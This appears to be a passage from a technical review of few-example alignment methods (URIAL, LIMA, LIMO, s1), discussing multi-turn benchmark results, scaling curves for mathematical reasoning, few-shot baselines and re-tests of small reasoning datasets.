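The Alpaca models had higher average scores than the LIMA models at every size, but only because of the first turn. On the second turn, the LIMA models scored slightly higher at all three sizes, although only the difference of 0.47 at 70B is large enough to be of much interest. The scores for the separate turns therefore don't support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the quantity of training data matters more than its quality for conversation. Both datasets seem to lack conversations. Huang and colleagues describe LIMA's dataset as 1,000 examples, which suggests that they left out the 30 dialogues, and their results can't show how much those would have helped.

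These second-turn scores for SFT are much worse than those Zhao and colleagues got from single-turn SFT on newer base models. The base models may explain part of the difference, since recent pretraining text often includes instructions and dialogues. The training settings may also matter, because Huang and colleagues cut the Alpaca training texts at 512 tokens, and an MT-Bench conversation is often longer than that by the second turn. A model trained only on short texts may have trouble with long ones for reasons unrelated to conversation.

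The two studies also disagree about how far URIAL trails the tuned model on the second turn with Llama-2-70B. Zhao and colleagues found a gap of 0.42 points, URIAL's smallest on that turn, but Huang and colleagues found a gap of 1.64. All of Huang and colleagues' scores for Llama-2-70B are lower, and URIAL's second-turn score differs most (4.34 against 6.61). Different judges or sampling settings could explain the differences.

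Huang and colleagues also tested the 70B model with a prompt that used ChatML, a format with special markers around each message, and GPT-4's answers to URIAL's three questions. This raised the second-turn score from 4.34 to 4.91. The gain may have come from clearer boundaries between messages, but it could also have come from the new answers. At 13B, using the same markers with URIAL's own answers made no real difference (2.66 against 2.78).

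The standard Llama-2 system prompt, which contains long safety instructions, lowered the 70B chat model's second-turn score from 5.98 to 5.21. Testers who follow the developer's recommendation to use it, as Lin and colleagues did, may therefore underestimate the chat model when comparing it with URIAL. Even with this system prompt, the chat model did better than both URIAL prompts.

### Longer conversations with missing information

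In MT-Bench, the second question builds on the first, but a judge can still grade it as a separate task. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, call such conversations "episodic" and argue that they make models look better than they are. Real users often leave out important information at first and supply it later, so the model has to combine several messages to do one task.

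To test this, Laban and Hayashi took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each one into pieces, which they call shards. In one original problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will probably say three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains only 12.

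The test then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It can see all the shards, and on each turn it reveals at most one, choosing whichever fits the conversation best.
2. The tested model replies freely. Nobody warns it that the user's instructions are incomplete.
3. GPT-4o-mini classifies the reply as an attempted answer or something else, such as a clarifying question.
4. If the reply is an attempt, the software extracts the answer and checks it with a method suited to the task.
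5. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has no more shards to reveal.

These rules are fairly lenient, since the model can try again after every message and needs only one correct answer. By the end it also has all the information it needs, which isn't always true with real users. Laban and Hayashi inspected several hundred conversations and found that fewer than 5% contained mistakes in the simulated user's messages or the grading. The mistakes hurt the tested model in fewer than 2% of the conversations.

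In one control condition, the model gets the original instruction in a single message. In the other, it gets all the shards at once as a bulleted list. If a model succeeds in both but fails when the shards come one at a time, the failure is due to splitting the instruction across turns rather than to the rewording. MT-Bench has no such control, because its second-turn questions differ from its first-turn ones.

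Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing Python functions and database queries, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance fell from 90% when models got the full instruction at once to 65% when it was split across turns. They give the average relative drop as 39% in the abstract and 35% in a figure caption. Every model got worse, from the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and performance dropped even in two-turn conversations.

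Most of the decline was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran the same tasks repeatedly and compared each model's best and worst conversations. The best were only slightly worse than with full instructions, but the gap between best and worst grew a lot. Models tended to write long replies, guess at missing details and propose a complete solution too early. They then relied too much on their own wrong answers when new information came in.

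*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the drop comes from a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not from a loss of ability. The paper reports a method that significantly reduces the drop on a range of models. If this explanation is right, a well-designed prompt might help a base model here as much as further training would. Laban and Hayashi's results partly fit it, since the models' best conversations stayed nearly as good.

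*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) cites several other tests of longer conversations, including MultiChallenge and ClarifyMT-Bench. MultiChallenge is a 2025 benchmark that its creators describe as realistic and challenging for frontier models. ClarifyMT-Bench is about asking users for clarification.

### Where this leaves few-example methods

It is unclear whether anyone has run URIAL, LIMA or a similar method on these longer tests. Zhao et al. and Huang et al. both stopped at two turns. Beyond that, the evidence on the two original methods is LIMA's twenty live conversations and URIAL's chat about a cocktail.

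URIAL may well do badly. Two of its three examples answer a short question with a long, complete response, and none asks the user for missing information. This is almost exactly the behaviour that Laban and Hayashi blame for the drop. LIMA's training answers are also mostly long and complete, and its 30 dialogues may not change how the model responds.

But tuned models are also much weaker on these tests, so a few-example method has a lower score to match. The fall from 90% to 65% on split instructions suggests that standard training hasn't solved conversation, even though the tuned models lost only about 0.6 points on the second turn of MT-Bench. If a few-example method matched a tuned model on split instructions, it might only be because both handle them poorly. A re-test should therefore report how each model does with the full instruction as well as the split one, and shouldn't treat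 an equal drop as equal ability.

In MT-Bench, each model continues from its own first answer, so a poor first answer can lower the second-turn score even if the model follows the conversation well. Testers could remove this effect by giving every model the same prewritten first exchange. Running the test both ways would show how much of URIAL's second-turn deficit comes from mistakes in its first answers.

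A conversation's length can itself cause failures. The URIAL prompt takes up about 1,000 tokens before the conversation starts, and two-turn examples take up more. LIMA's training texts stopped at 2,048 tokens, which a few long answers will fill. Testers should record how many tokens each conversation uses and check whether failures begin when it exceeds the context window or the training length. Once the first message falls outside the context window, it can't affect the model's answers, and this will look like forgetting.

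## Testing reasoning as the number of examples grows

Under the superficial alignment hypothesis, fine-tuning only teaches format, so accuracy on questions with known answers should rise while the model learns how to lay out its answers, then level off. If accuracy keeps rising long after the format is right, the extra examples must be doing more than teaching format.

### Accuracy from 100 to 10,000 examples

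Raghavendra and colleagues ran this test on Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models. They fine-tuned a separate model for each ability and each amount of data, from 100 examples up to 10,000 or until the training set ran out. Every run updated all the model's weights and made three passes over the data. The models then answered test questions with no examples in the prompt. There were four abilities:

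- mathematics, with up to 7,500 school problems from GSM8K for training and other GSM8K problems for the test
- multi-hop questions, with 2,700 for training and 100 for the test
- coding, with 10,000 exercises for training and HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems, for the test
- instruction following, with training examples from either Conifer, whose prompts contain many constraints, or Dolly, whose prompts are simpler, and IFEval for the test

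Accuracy rose with more examples in every case, roughly following a power law:

P = a × D^(1/b)

Here *P* is accuracy in per cent, *D* is the number of training examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results. Multiplying the number of examples by 10 multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/b), so a smaller *b* means faster growth.

For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66. Ten times as much data therefore multiplies accuracy by 10^(1/7.66), or 1.35. The fitted curve gives 36% at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 (the measured score was 46.5%) and 62% at the full 7,500. The same calculation for the other fits gives these relative gains in accuracy from ten times the data:

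| Training data | *b*, Llama-3-8B | Gain, Llama-3-8B | Gain, Mistral-7B | Gain, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.66 | 35% | 59% | 52% |
| Multi-hop questions | 7.77 | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Coding | 23.43 | 10% | 14% | 38% |
| Instruction following, Conifer | 11.90 | 21% | 28% | 26% |
| Instruction following, Dolly | 21.12 | 12% | 16% | 17% |

Mathematics scores clearly don't level off at 100 examples, or even at 1,000. The coding trend on Llama-3-8B is much less clear. The fitted curve rises only from 33% at 100 examples to 40% at 10,000, and with 164 test problems each score has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, so the rise is hard to distinguish from levelling off.

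The two instruction-following rows show that the slope also depends on the training data. Both rows use the same test, but accuracy grows nearly twice as fast with Conifer, whose prompts resemble the test's, as with Dolly. A flat curve can therefore mean that the examples were unsuitable rather than that the model had nothing left to learn.

A power law is also poorly suited to detecting a plateau because it always rises. For Llama-3-8B on mathematics, the fitted curve reaches 100% at about 280,000 examples and then predicts impossible scores above that. Each curve also has only about five points, too few to say much about its shape. A better test would fit a second formula that can level off and compare how accurately the two predict held-out points.

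Models given more examples also trained for longer. With three passes and the published batch sizes, the smaller models received 150 weight updates when trained on 100 examples and about 1,400 when trained on 7,500. LIMA, by comparison, used up to 15 passes over its 1,000 examples. Some of the apparent benefit of more examples may come from longer training. Testers could check this by training on the small sets for as many updates as on the large ones.

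### Where the curve flattens and where it doesn't

Mathematical performance also kept improving with more examples in other experiments. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned LLaMA and Llama-2 models on fractions of GSM8K's training set, from 1/32 to the whole. Each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points, at least from an eighth of the set upwards, and better base models gained less from each doubling.

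The most useful comparison is between chat and mathematics. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data Composition*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters separately on chat, mathematics and code, using between 1/256 of each dataset and all of it. The MT-Bench score rose quickly up to about 1,000 chat examples and slowly after that, while GSM8K accuracy kept rising with more mathematics examples. Coding scores were irregular on the two smaller models and rose steadily on the largest.

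LIMA's 1,000 examples therefore look about right for the kind of test used to evaluate LIMA, but that doesn't mean the same number is enough for other kinds.

The two needs don't seem to conflict much. When Dong and colleagues combined about 1,500 chat examples with varying amounts of mathematics and code, mathematics performance improved almost exactly as it did with the full chat dataset, and the MT-Bench score did not change significantly. Someone building an assistant could probably keep a LIMA-sized set for conversation and add as many mathematics examples as they can find.

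*Skywork-Math* (2024) reports that accuracy on GSM8K and MATH was still rising between 2.1 and 2.5 million synthetic training examples. The last batch also contained harder problems, which may explain the gain better than the number of examples does. With enough data, the Mistral and Llama-2 versions caught up with a version built on DeepSeekMath, a base model with extra mathematical pretraining. Fine-tuning on this scale seems to partly substitute for pretraining, and it provides little evidence about what alignment with a few examples can or can't teach.

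### Format errors and reasoning errors

A rising curve doesn't show what the model is learning, since the model might still be slowly learning the format. To find out, Raghavendra and colleagues collected wrong answers to mathematics and multi-hop questions from the Llama-3-8B base model and from versions trained on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set.

GPT-4o then checked each wrong answer separately for each type of error. A mathematics answer had a format error if it didn't give an explanation, then a marker, then the final number. It had a reasoning error if any step relied on a misunderstanding of the problem or on faulty logic. Arithmetic mistakes were a third type, and one answer could have errors of every type.

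Format errors mostly disappeared by 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling as the training set grew. This is good evidence that the later accuracy gains come from something other than formatting.

Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how closely each type of error tracked the total number of mistakes, using r², which is 1 when two quantities plotted against each other form a straight line. Reasoning errors had an r² of 0.98 on mathematics and 0.99 on multi-hop questions, while format errors had 0.93 and 0.83.

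These figures add very little. They seem to rest on four models per task, and with four points, two unrelated quantities would reach an r² of 0.83 about 9% of the time. All four correlations are high, and the difference between 0.98 and 0.93 is far too small to interpret. The comparison is also uneven. Most wrong answers from a trained model contain a reasoning error, so the number of reasoning errors is nearly the same as the total, and the two are almost certain to rise and fall together.

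The labels may be biased as well. GPT-4o's instructions for finding reasoning errors in mathematics stated that the answer was incorrect, which probably encouraged it to find errors. A re-test could mix in correct answers without identifying them, and have people check a sample of the labels.

Even if every label is right, fewer reasoning errors can mean that the model has learned to reason better or that it more reliably uses an ability it already had. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities when they write that models improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Their experiment can't separate the two, because none of their models had worked examples in the prompt.

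### What the base model can do with a few examples

If a base model can solve the problems when its prompt includes a few worked examples, its pretrained weights must already contain the ability. Fine-tuning may then mainly let the model use that ability without the examples.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the Llama-3-8B base model solved 55.3% of GSM8K problems with four worked examples in the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues trained the same base model on 1,000 examples, and their version solved 46.5%. That is 8.8 points lower, a far larger gap than sampling error could explain.

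Meta's own figure is slightly higher, at 57.2% (± 2.7 points) for the 8B base model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), though that model appears to be from the slightly later 3.1 release. The paper also lists scores for Mistral-7B and the 70B Llama model, presumably with worked examples too. The table compares these scores, and one for Llama-2-7B from Yuan and colleagues, with the accuracy that the power-law fits give after fine-tuning.

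| Base model | Examples in prompt, no training (%) | Trained on 100 (%) | Trained on 1,000 (%) | Trained on 7,500 (%) | Training examples needed to match the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.6 | 10 | 15 | 22 | about 900 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.5 | 21 | 33 | 49 | more than 7,500 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.3 | 36 | 48 | 62 | about 3,000 |
| Llama-3-70B | 83.7 | 53 | 69 | 86 | about 6,000 |

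On Llama-3-8B, accuracy rises by about 27 points between 100 and 7,500 training examples. Roughly 20 of those points only bring the model up to the accuracy it already reached with four examples in its prompt. Mistral-7B stays below its four-example accuracy even after training on the full set. Most of the rise on these newer models is therefore consistent with better access to an existing ability, and the power law is much weaker evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis than it first appears.

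This result is still evidence against the claim that a small training set is enough. Users don't normally put four solved problems in the prompt before asking a mathematics question, and training on 100 examples was a poor substitute for them. Under the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the prompt would count as a very short program for reaching the same score.

Memorised test problems probably don't explain the base models' scores. Meta found that 41% of GSM8K's test problems contained text that overlapped with the pretraining data, but estimated that the overlap raised the 8B model's score by 0.0 points. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned models on GSM1k, a private set of similar problems, and saw a similar trend.

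#### Why the comparison could be unfair to fine-tuning

The scores in the table come from different teams, and the fine-tuned ones may be too low. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on all of GSM8K's training problems and reached 41.6%. Raghavendra and colleagues' fit gives about 22% for the same base model trained on about as many problems.

Sampling settings may explain part of this difference. Yuan and colleagues always picked the most likely token, while Raghavendra and colleagues used a temperature of 0.4 and a repetition penalty of 1.1. Arithmetic often requires writing the same number several times, and a repetition penalty makes that less likely. If a better procedure raised the Llama-3-8B scores too, fine-tuning would beat the prompt with fewer examples and by a wider margin.

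Yuan and colleagues' own figures show a much larger benefit from training, though on older models:

| Base model | 8 examples in the prompt (%) | Trained on all of GSM8K (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 11.0 | 35.9 | 24.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14.6 | 41.6 | 27.0 |
| LLaMA 13B | 17.8 | 43.0 | 25.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 28.7 | 50.0 | 21.3 |
| LLaMA 33B | 35.6 | 54.6 | 19.0 |

Prompting scored far below fine-tuning here. The strongest base model gained least from fine-tuning, and Yuan and colleagues found that better models need more fine-tuning data to beat the scores they get from prompting. They suggest that better models have already learned more reasoning during pretraining, which fits the small gains on Llama-3.

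A single prompted attempt can also understate a base model's ability. Yuan and colleagues also tested majority voting, where the model answers each problem 100 times and only its most common answer counts. Voting raised the prompted LLaMA 33B's score from 35.6% to 53.1%, nearly matching one attempt by the fine-tuned version. The larger model could apparently find most of the answers, but not reliably. Voting raised LLaMA 7B's score only from 11.0% to 18.1%, about half the fine-tuned version's score, so training probably added more to the smaller model.

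Accuracy can also rise without new problems or new human solutions. Yuan and colleagues had each fine-tuned model attempt every training problem 100 times, added its distinct correct solutions to the training data, and trained the base model again. This raised LLaMA 7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. The researchers used the known answers to filter the solutions, but the model generated the reasoning itself. More training examples can therefore help a model use abilities it already has, so a rising curve alone doesn't show that it has learned something new.

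#### A better version of the test

The control should come from the same team, on the same base model, with the same scoring software. At least these scores belong side by side:

- the base model with no examples in the prompt
- the base model with four to eight worked examples
- the same prompt with majority voting over many attempts
- the fine-tuned models, with and without the worked examples
- the developer's tuned model, also with and without them

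The last comparison matters because Raghavendra and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning. They leave open how RLHF would change the curves.

Many base models now do so well on GSM8K that training has little room to show an effect. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's base version solves 89.8% of it, and even the 1.7-billion-parameter version solves 75.4%. MATH is harder. Qwen3-8B's base version solves 60.8% of it, compared with 20.5% for Llama-3-8B. A few-example control is also more necessary on these newer models, including those used in the 2025 work on small reasoning datasets.

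### LIMA's examples against the task's own

Llama-3-8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, even though GPT-4o usually preferred its answers to those of the version trained on GSM8K. The base model can solve more than half of these problems when it sees four worked examples, so the low score doesn't show that it lacked the ability. Training on LIMA's examples didn't bring out that ability in a form that could be scored as correct, and it may have made the ability harder to elicit.

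The GSM8K-trained version had an advantage because its training problems came from the same source as the test. A fairer comparison would give both versions the same worked examples at test time. If the LIMA version then scored about 55%, its training would have left its ability to solve these problems intact, but if it still scored far lower, the training would have damaged that ability.

LIMA did better on a test that required reasoning about new information. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote multi-hop questions about 100 news events from after the model's training data ended. One question was who fathered the artist with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. They put the relevant event in the prompt, so the model had to use it and then reason one step further.

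The Llama-3-8B base model answered 34% correctly, the LIMA version 48%, and a version trained on older multi-hop questions 71%. LIMA's examples seem to have helped the model use the new fact, although they didn't focus on this kind of question. Training on multi-hop reasoning helped much more. With 100 questions, the multi-hop version's lead is clear, but LIMA's lead over the base model is less certain. The multi-hop version again had the advantage of having trained on this type of question, but none of its training examples contained the new facts.

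### URIAL on mathematics, reasoning and coding

Zhao and colleagues break down their MT-Bench scores by category, which is the best available evidence of how URIAL handles such questions. Each score is an average over both turns.

| Base model | Maths, URIAL | Maths, tuned | Reasoning, URIAL | Reasoning, tuned | Coding, URIAL | Coding, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.60 | 2.40 | 3.45 | 5.20 | 1.65 | 2.95 |
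| Llama-2-70B | 3.60 | 4.10 | 6.10 | 5.95 | 4.15 | 3.75 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.60 | 5.05 | 3.50 | 6.15 | 4.15 | 5.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.80 | 7.35 | 4.95 | 6.25 | 4.35 | 7.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 6.50 | 3.95 | 5.70 | 4.35 | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 3.40 | 3.95 | 4.90 | 6.30 | 4.60 | 4.35 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 3.35 | 3.40 | 4.50 | 6.50 | 3.80 | 5.45 |
| Mixtral-8x22B (4-bit) | 5.85 | 7.03 | 6.00 | 7.00 | 5.25 | 7.10 |
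| GPT-4 | 5.98 | 6.80 | 6.90 | 9.00 | 5.55 | 8.55 |
| Mean | 3.71 | 5.18 | 4.92 | 6.45 | 4.21 | 5.82 |

URIAL scored higher in only three of these 27 comparisons, twice on Llama-2-70B and once on Mistral-7B-v0.1. It never scored higher on mathematics, although it came within 0.05 points on Mistral-7B-v0.2. The mathematics gap was largest on the three Llama-3 and 3.1 models, at 2.45 to 3.55 points.

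URIAL trails by 1.46 points on mathematics, 1.53 on reasoning and 1.61 on coding. These gaps are close to its average deficit of 1.44 over all eight categories, so they don't suggest that reasoning is a special weakness. The figures include the second turn, so URIAL's trouble with conversation also lowers its scores. First-turn scores by category would be more informative.

Each category has only ten questions. If scores vary as much as assumed earlier, the 95% interval extends about 1.5 points each way. The large gaps on Llama-3 are still clear, but most of the mathematics gaps on the other models aren't.

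URIAL's repetition penalty may also have made coding and math questions harder for the base models, the only models Zhao and colleagues applied it to. Code repeats variable names and brackets, and calculations repeat numbers, so the penalty could turn a correct solution into a wrong one. Zhao and colleagues also ran tests without the penalty, but they don't break those results down by category.

The Llama-3-70B base model solves about 84% of GSM8K's problems in Meta's test but scored 3.80 out of 10 on MT-Bench mathematics with URIAL, which shows how misleading a single prompt can be. MT-Bench has different questions and stricter grading than a single right-or-wrong check, but URIAL's prompt did include a solved GSM8K problem. Running URIAL on GSM8K without the repetition penalty, and comparing it with a plain prompt of worked problems, would show whether URIAL's conversational examples hold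 back the base model's mathematical ability.

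## Checking the results of small reasoning datasets

Raghavendra and colleagues found that accuracy on school mathematics kept rising up to 7,500 training examples. Two papers from early 2025 seem to conflict with this. In each, an open model trained on about a thousand worked solutions outscored o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on competition mathematics. These are the strongest results in favour of few-example training for reasoning, but they look less impressive in light of later re-tests.

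### Two datasets of about a thousand problems

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) narrowed tens of millions of problems to 817. They removed problems that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then those that stronger models solved too often. The stronger models included DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning that, unlike RLHF, rewards answers that software can check. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1. The team kept correct solutions with clear steps and frequent checking.

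For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) chose 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,029. They looked for questions that were hard for two Qwen models and needed long reasoning, and they aimed to cover many subjects. Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model wrote the reasoning and solution for each question. A grader model judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. The team allowed incorrect solutions because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning.

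Both teams started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned. Their results therefore show that a few examples can turn an ordinary assistant into one that reasons at length before answering. The earlier tuning may have contributed to these results, so we can't tell from them what the same examples would do for a base model.

The published scores are percentages on AIME 2024 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions):

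| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1 team's figures | none | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, LIMO team's figures | none | 16.5 | 79.4 | 48.0 |
| s1 | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1 | 94.8 | 66.7 |
| o1-preview (reinforcement learning) | undisclosed | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| o1 (reinforcement learning) | undisclosed | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |
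| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | well over 800,000 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

The models trained on the two small datasets both beat o1-preview on mathematics but not on science. The full o1 and R1 still scored 17 to 23 points higher than they did on AIME.

The s1 score includes budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software prevents it and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model recheck its work. This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7, or two more problems out of 30. Wu (2025) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that longer reasoning appears to help s1 largely because a length limit that cuts the model off early lowers its score.

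### What happened when others re-ran the models

One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so luck can affect a score a lot. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could change significantly between runs with the same settings, because a tiny numerical difference can change one token and eventually the whole answer.

Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, ran each model eight times on AIME 2024 and averaged the results. LIMO scored 53.8%, close to its published score, but s1 scored 35.8%, about 21 points below its published score. Sun and colleagues suggest that published scores sometimes come from a single lucky run. But they sampled at temperature 1, while the s1 team used temperature 0, and s1's published score without "Wait" was only 50.0%, so luck may explain only part of the drop.

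Results on AIME 2025, which came out after s1, also suggest that s1's first score overstated its ability. Without "Wait", s1 fell from 50.0% on the 2024 problems to 26.7% on the 2025 problems. The new test was probably harder, since R1 also fell from 79.8% to 70.0% and LIMO from 56.3% to 44.6%, but s1 lost more than twice as many points as R1.

The LIMO team had also trained the same starting model on OpenThoughts, a set of 114,000 solutions by R1. That model scored 50.2% on AIME 2024, which the team took as evidence that 817 good examples beat 114,000 less carefully selected ones. But in Sun and colleagues' tests, OpenThinker-32B, a public model trained on a dataset of about that size, scored 64.2%, ten points above LIMO. The scores of the two models trained on large datasets may differ because of how well each team trained its model.

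The evidence in s1 that more data doesn't help is also weak. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the selected 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −13 to +20 points, so the extra data could still have a large benefit.

The value of careful selection is also in doubt. In the s1 paper, training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%, well below the score for the chosen set. But Sun and colleagues trained on 1,000 random mathematics problems with correct solutions by R1 and got 55.7%, averaged over four training runs. In the same tests, s1.1, a later version of s1 that combines the s1 team's chosen questions with solutions by R1, scored 56.3%. Almost any set of mathematics problems seems to be good enough when the solutions come from R1.

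### Which problems a thousand examples can reach

Sun and colleagues sorted the 30 AIME 2024 problems into four levels of difficulty. These are the average scores at each level:

| Model | Easy (4 problems) | Medium (10) | Hard (12) | Extremely hard (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| + 100 solutions by R1 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| + 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 |
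| + 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 |
| + 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenThinker2-32B (about 1 million) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 |
| QwQ-32B (reinforcement learning) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 70.8 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reinforcement learning) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 78.1 | 9.4 |

Nearly all the improvement at the medium level comes from the first thousand examples, while scores at the hard level keep rising long after that, to about 65% with a million. A hundred examples made the model worse than no examples, so this kind of training seems to need at least several hundred.

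The difficulty levels are partly circular, because Sun and colleagues defined a medium problem as one that models trained on small datasets solve more than half the time. Such models were bound to do well on medium problems. But the definition doesn't explain why the score jumps from 14% to 93%, or why the same training barely helps on the extremely hard problems.

Hard problems have more steps, and each step is another chance to fail. If the steps are independent, the chance of solving the whole problem is the product of the chances of getting each step right:

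P(correct) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ.

Sun and colleagues split one geometry problem into four steps and tested each separately. LIMO could do every step, but not reliably enough to consistently do all four in a row. It got the steps right 100%, 87.5%, 87.5% and 25% of the time, which multiplies to 19%, and solved the full problem in one of eight attempts. QwQ-32B got the first three steps right every time and the last 87.5% of the time, and solved the full problem in six of eight attempts.

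This helps reconcile the LIMO and s1 results with the rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found. A thousand examples can teach a model to work at length and check itself, which is enough for problems with a few steps. Longer problems also require reliability, which keeps improving with more data.

### Three explanations for the gains

LIMO and s1 may work because the starting model could already reason, because its pretraining text contained an unusually large amount of mathematics, or because the examples came from a teacher model trained with reinforcement learning.

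Both teams favour the idea that the starting model already had the ability. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that training on 1,000 examples "just activates" it, and compare this to the superficial alignment hypothesis. If so, the ability was hard to bring out by sampling the starting model repeatedly. Given eight attempts at each problem, that model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved only a third of the AIME 2024 problems at least once, while s1.1 solved 56% on average in a single attempt. The s1 team also took the most common of up to 64 answers from the starting model, and this still scored below s1. The starting model might solve more of the problems with more attempts or if the software made it think for longer.

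The LIMO team tested the role of pretraining by training an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It reached 10.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 57.1% for the version built on Qwen2.5. The two models have the same architecture and size, but Qwen2.5's pretraining text had more and better mathematics and code. This is good evidence that the starting model matters a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because both starting models had already been tuned and their tuning may also have differed.

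The best evidence for the teacher's influence comes from s1.1, which kept s1's questions but replaced Gemini's solutions with R1's. The AIME 2025 score without "Wait" rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. Sun and colleagues also found that R1's solutions worked better than Gemini's on the same questions. When they trained models on different areas of mathematics, GPT-4o-mini judged about half of the models' solutions to medium-difficulty problems almost identical to R1's in strategy, and the rest mostly similar.

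Neither comparison shows whether the teacher's reinforcement learning made the difference, since both replace one reasoning model with another. LIMO comes closer by testing 100,000 conventional step-by-step solutions. Training on these lowered the starting model's AIME score from 16.5% to 6.5%, so even a large number of conventional solutions could not replace the kind R1 writes.

The number of examples used to train a student model doesn't include the training its teacher needed. According to *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model typically uses tens of thousands of problems and thousands of training steps. Distillation trains a student on a teacher's outputs, so the student can skip this. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) cites several studies in which distillation from a large reasoning model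 took fewer resources than reinforcement learning and was notably more effective for small models. If LIMO and s1 depend on such teachers, they show that a thousand examples can transfer reasoning to a student once another model has been trained to reason.

The three explanations can all be partly true. About half of s1's solutions were wrong, so the teacher probably passed on habits, such as long working and frequent checks, more than correct mathematics. Those habits would be of little use to a model that didn't know the mathematics already. These controls would help show how much each explanation contributes:

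| Control | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Sample the starting model hundreds of times per problem, with room for long answers | If it can already solve what the fine-tuned model solves, the examples mostly made an existing ability reliable |
| Train checkpoints from before and after midtraining on the same examples | A much larger gain on the later checkpoint would point to the mathematics added late in pretraining |
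| Keep the questions but use solutions by people, by the starting model itself and by an RL-trained teacher | If only the RL-trained teacher's solutions help, its training supplied something the others lack |
| Start from a true base model as well as its tuned version | The difference would show how much the developer's earlier tuning contributed |

Yuan and colleagues' experiment, in which LLaMA 7B improved by training on its own correct solutions, is an early version of the third control.

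### How short an adaptation can be

One way to compare these cases is the program-length measure of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, which counts the bits needed to bring a model to a target score. To keep programs short, they compress prompts and training examples with the model itself, so text that the model predicts well takes very few bits.

On GSM8K, their three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%. This experiment, like most of theirs, used the checkpoint from the end of the first pretraining stage, before midtraining added instruction data and thinking traces. The result is fairly strong evidence that ordinary pretraining already gives a large model the ability to solve school math problems.

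Pretrained models needed much longer programs to reach their best scores. Olmo 3 7B needed about 625 kilobytes to reach its maximum of 67.6% on GSM8K, and the smaller SmolLM3 3B needed about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its own maximum. A randomly initialised copy of Olmo 3 7B never scored above 1.1%, however long the program, so these scores depend on pretraining. After post-training (the developer's SFT and later stages), lengthening the program beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made almost no difference, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the length needed for strong performance at less than a kilobyte.

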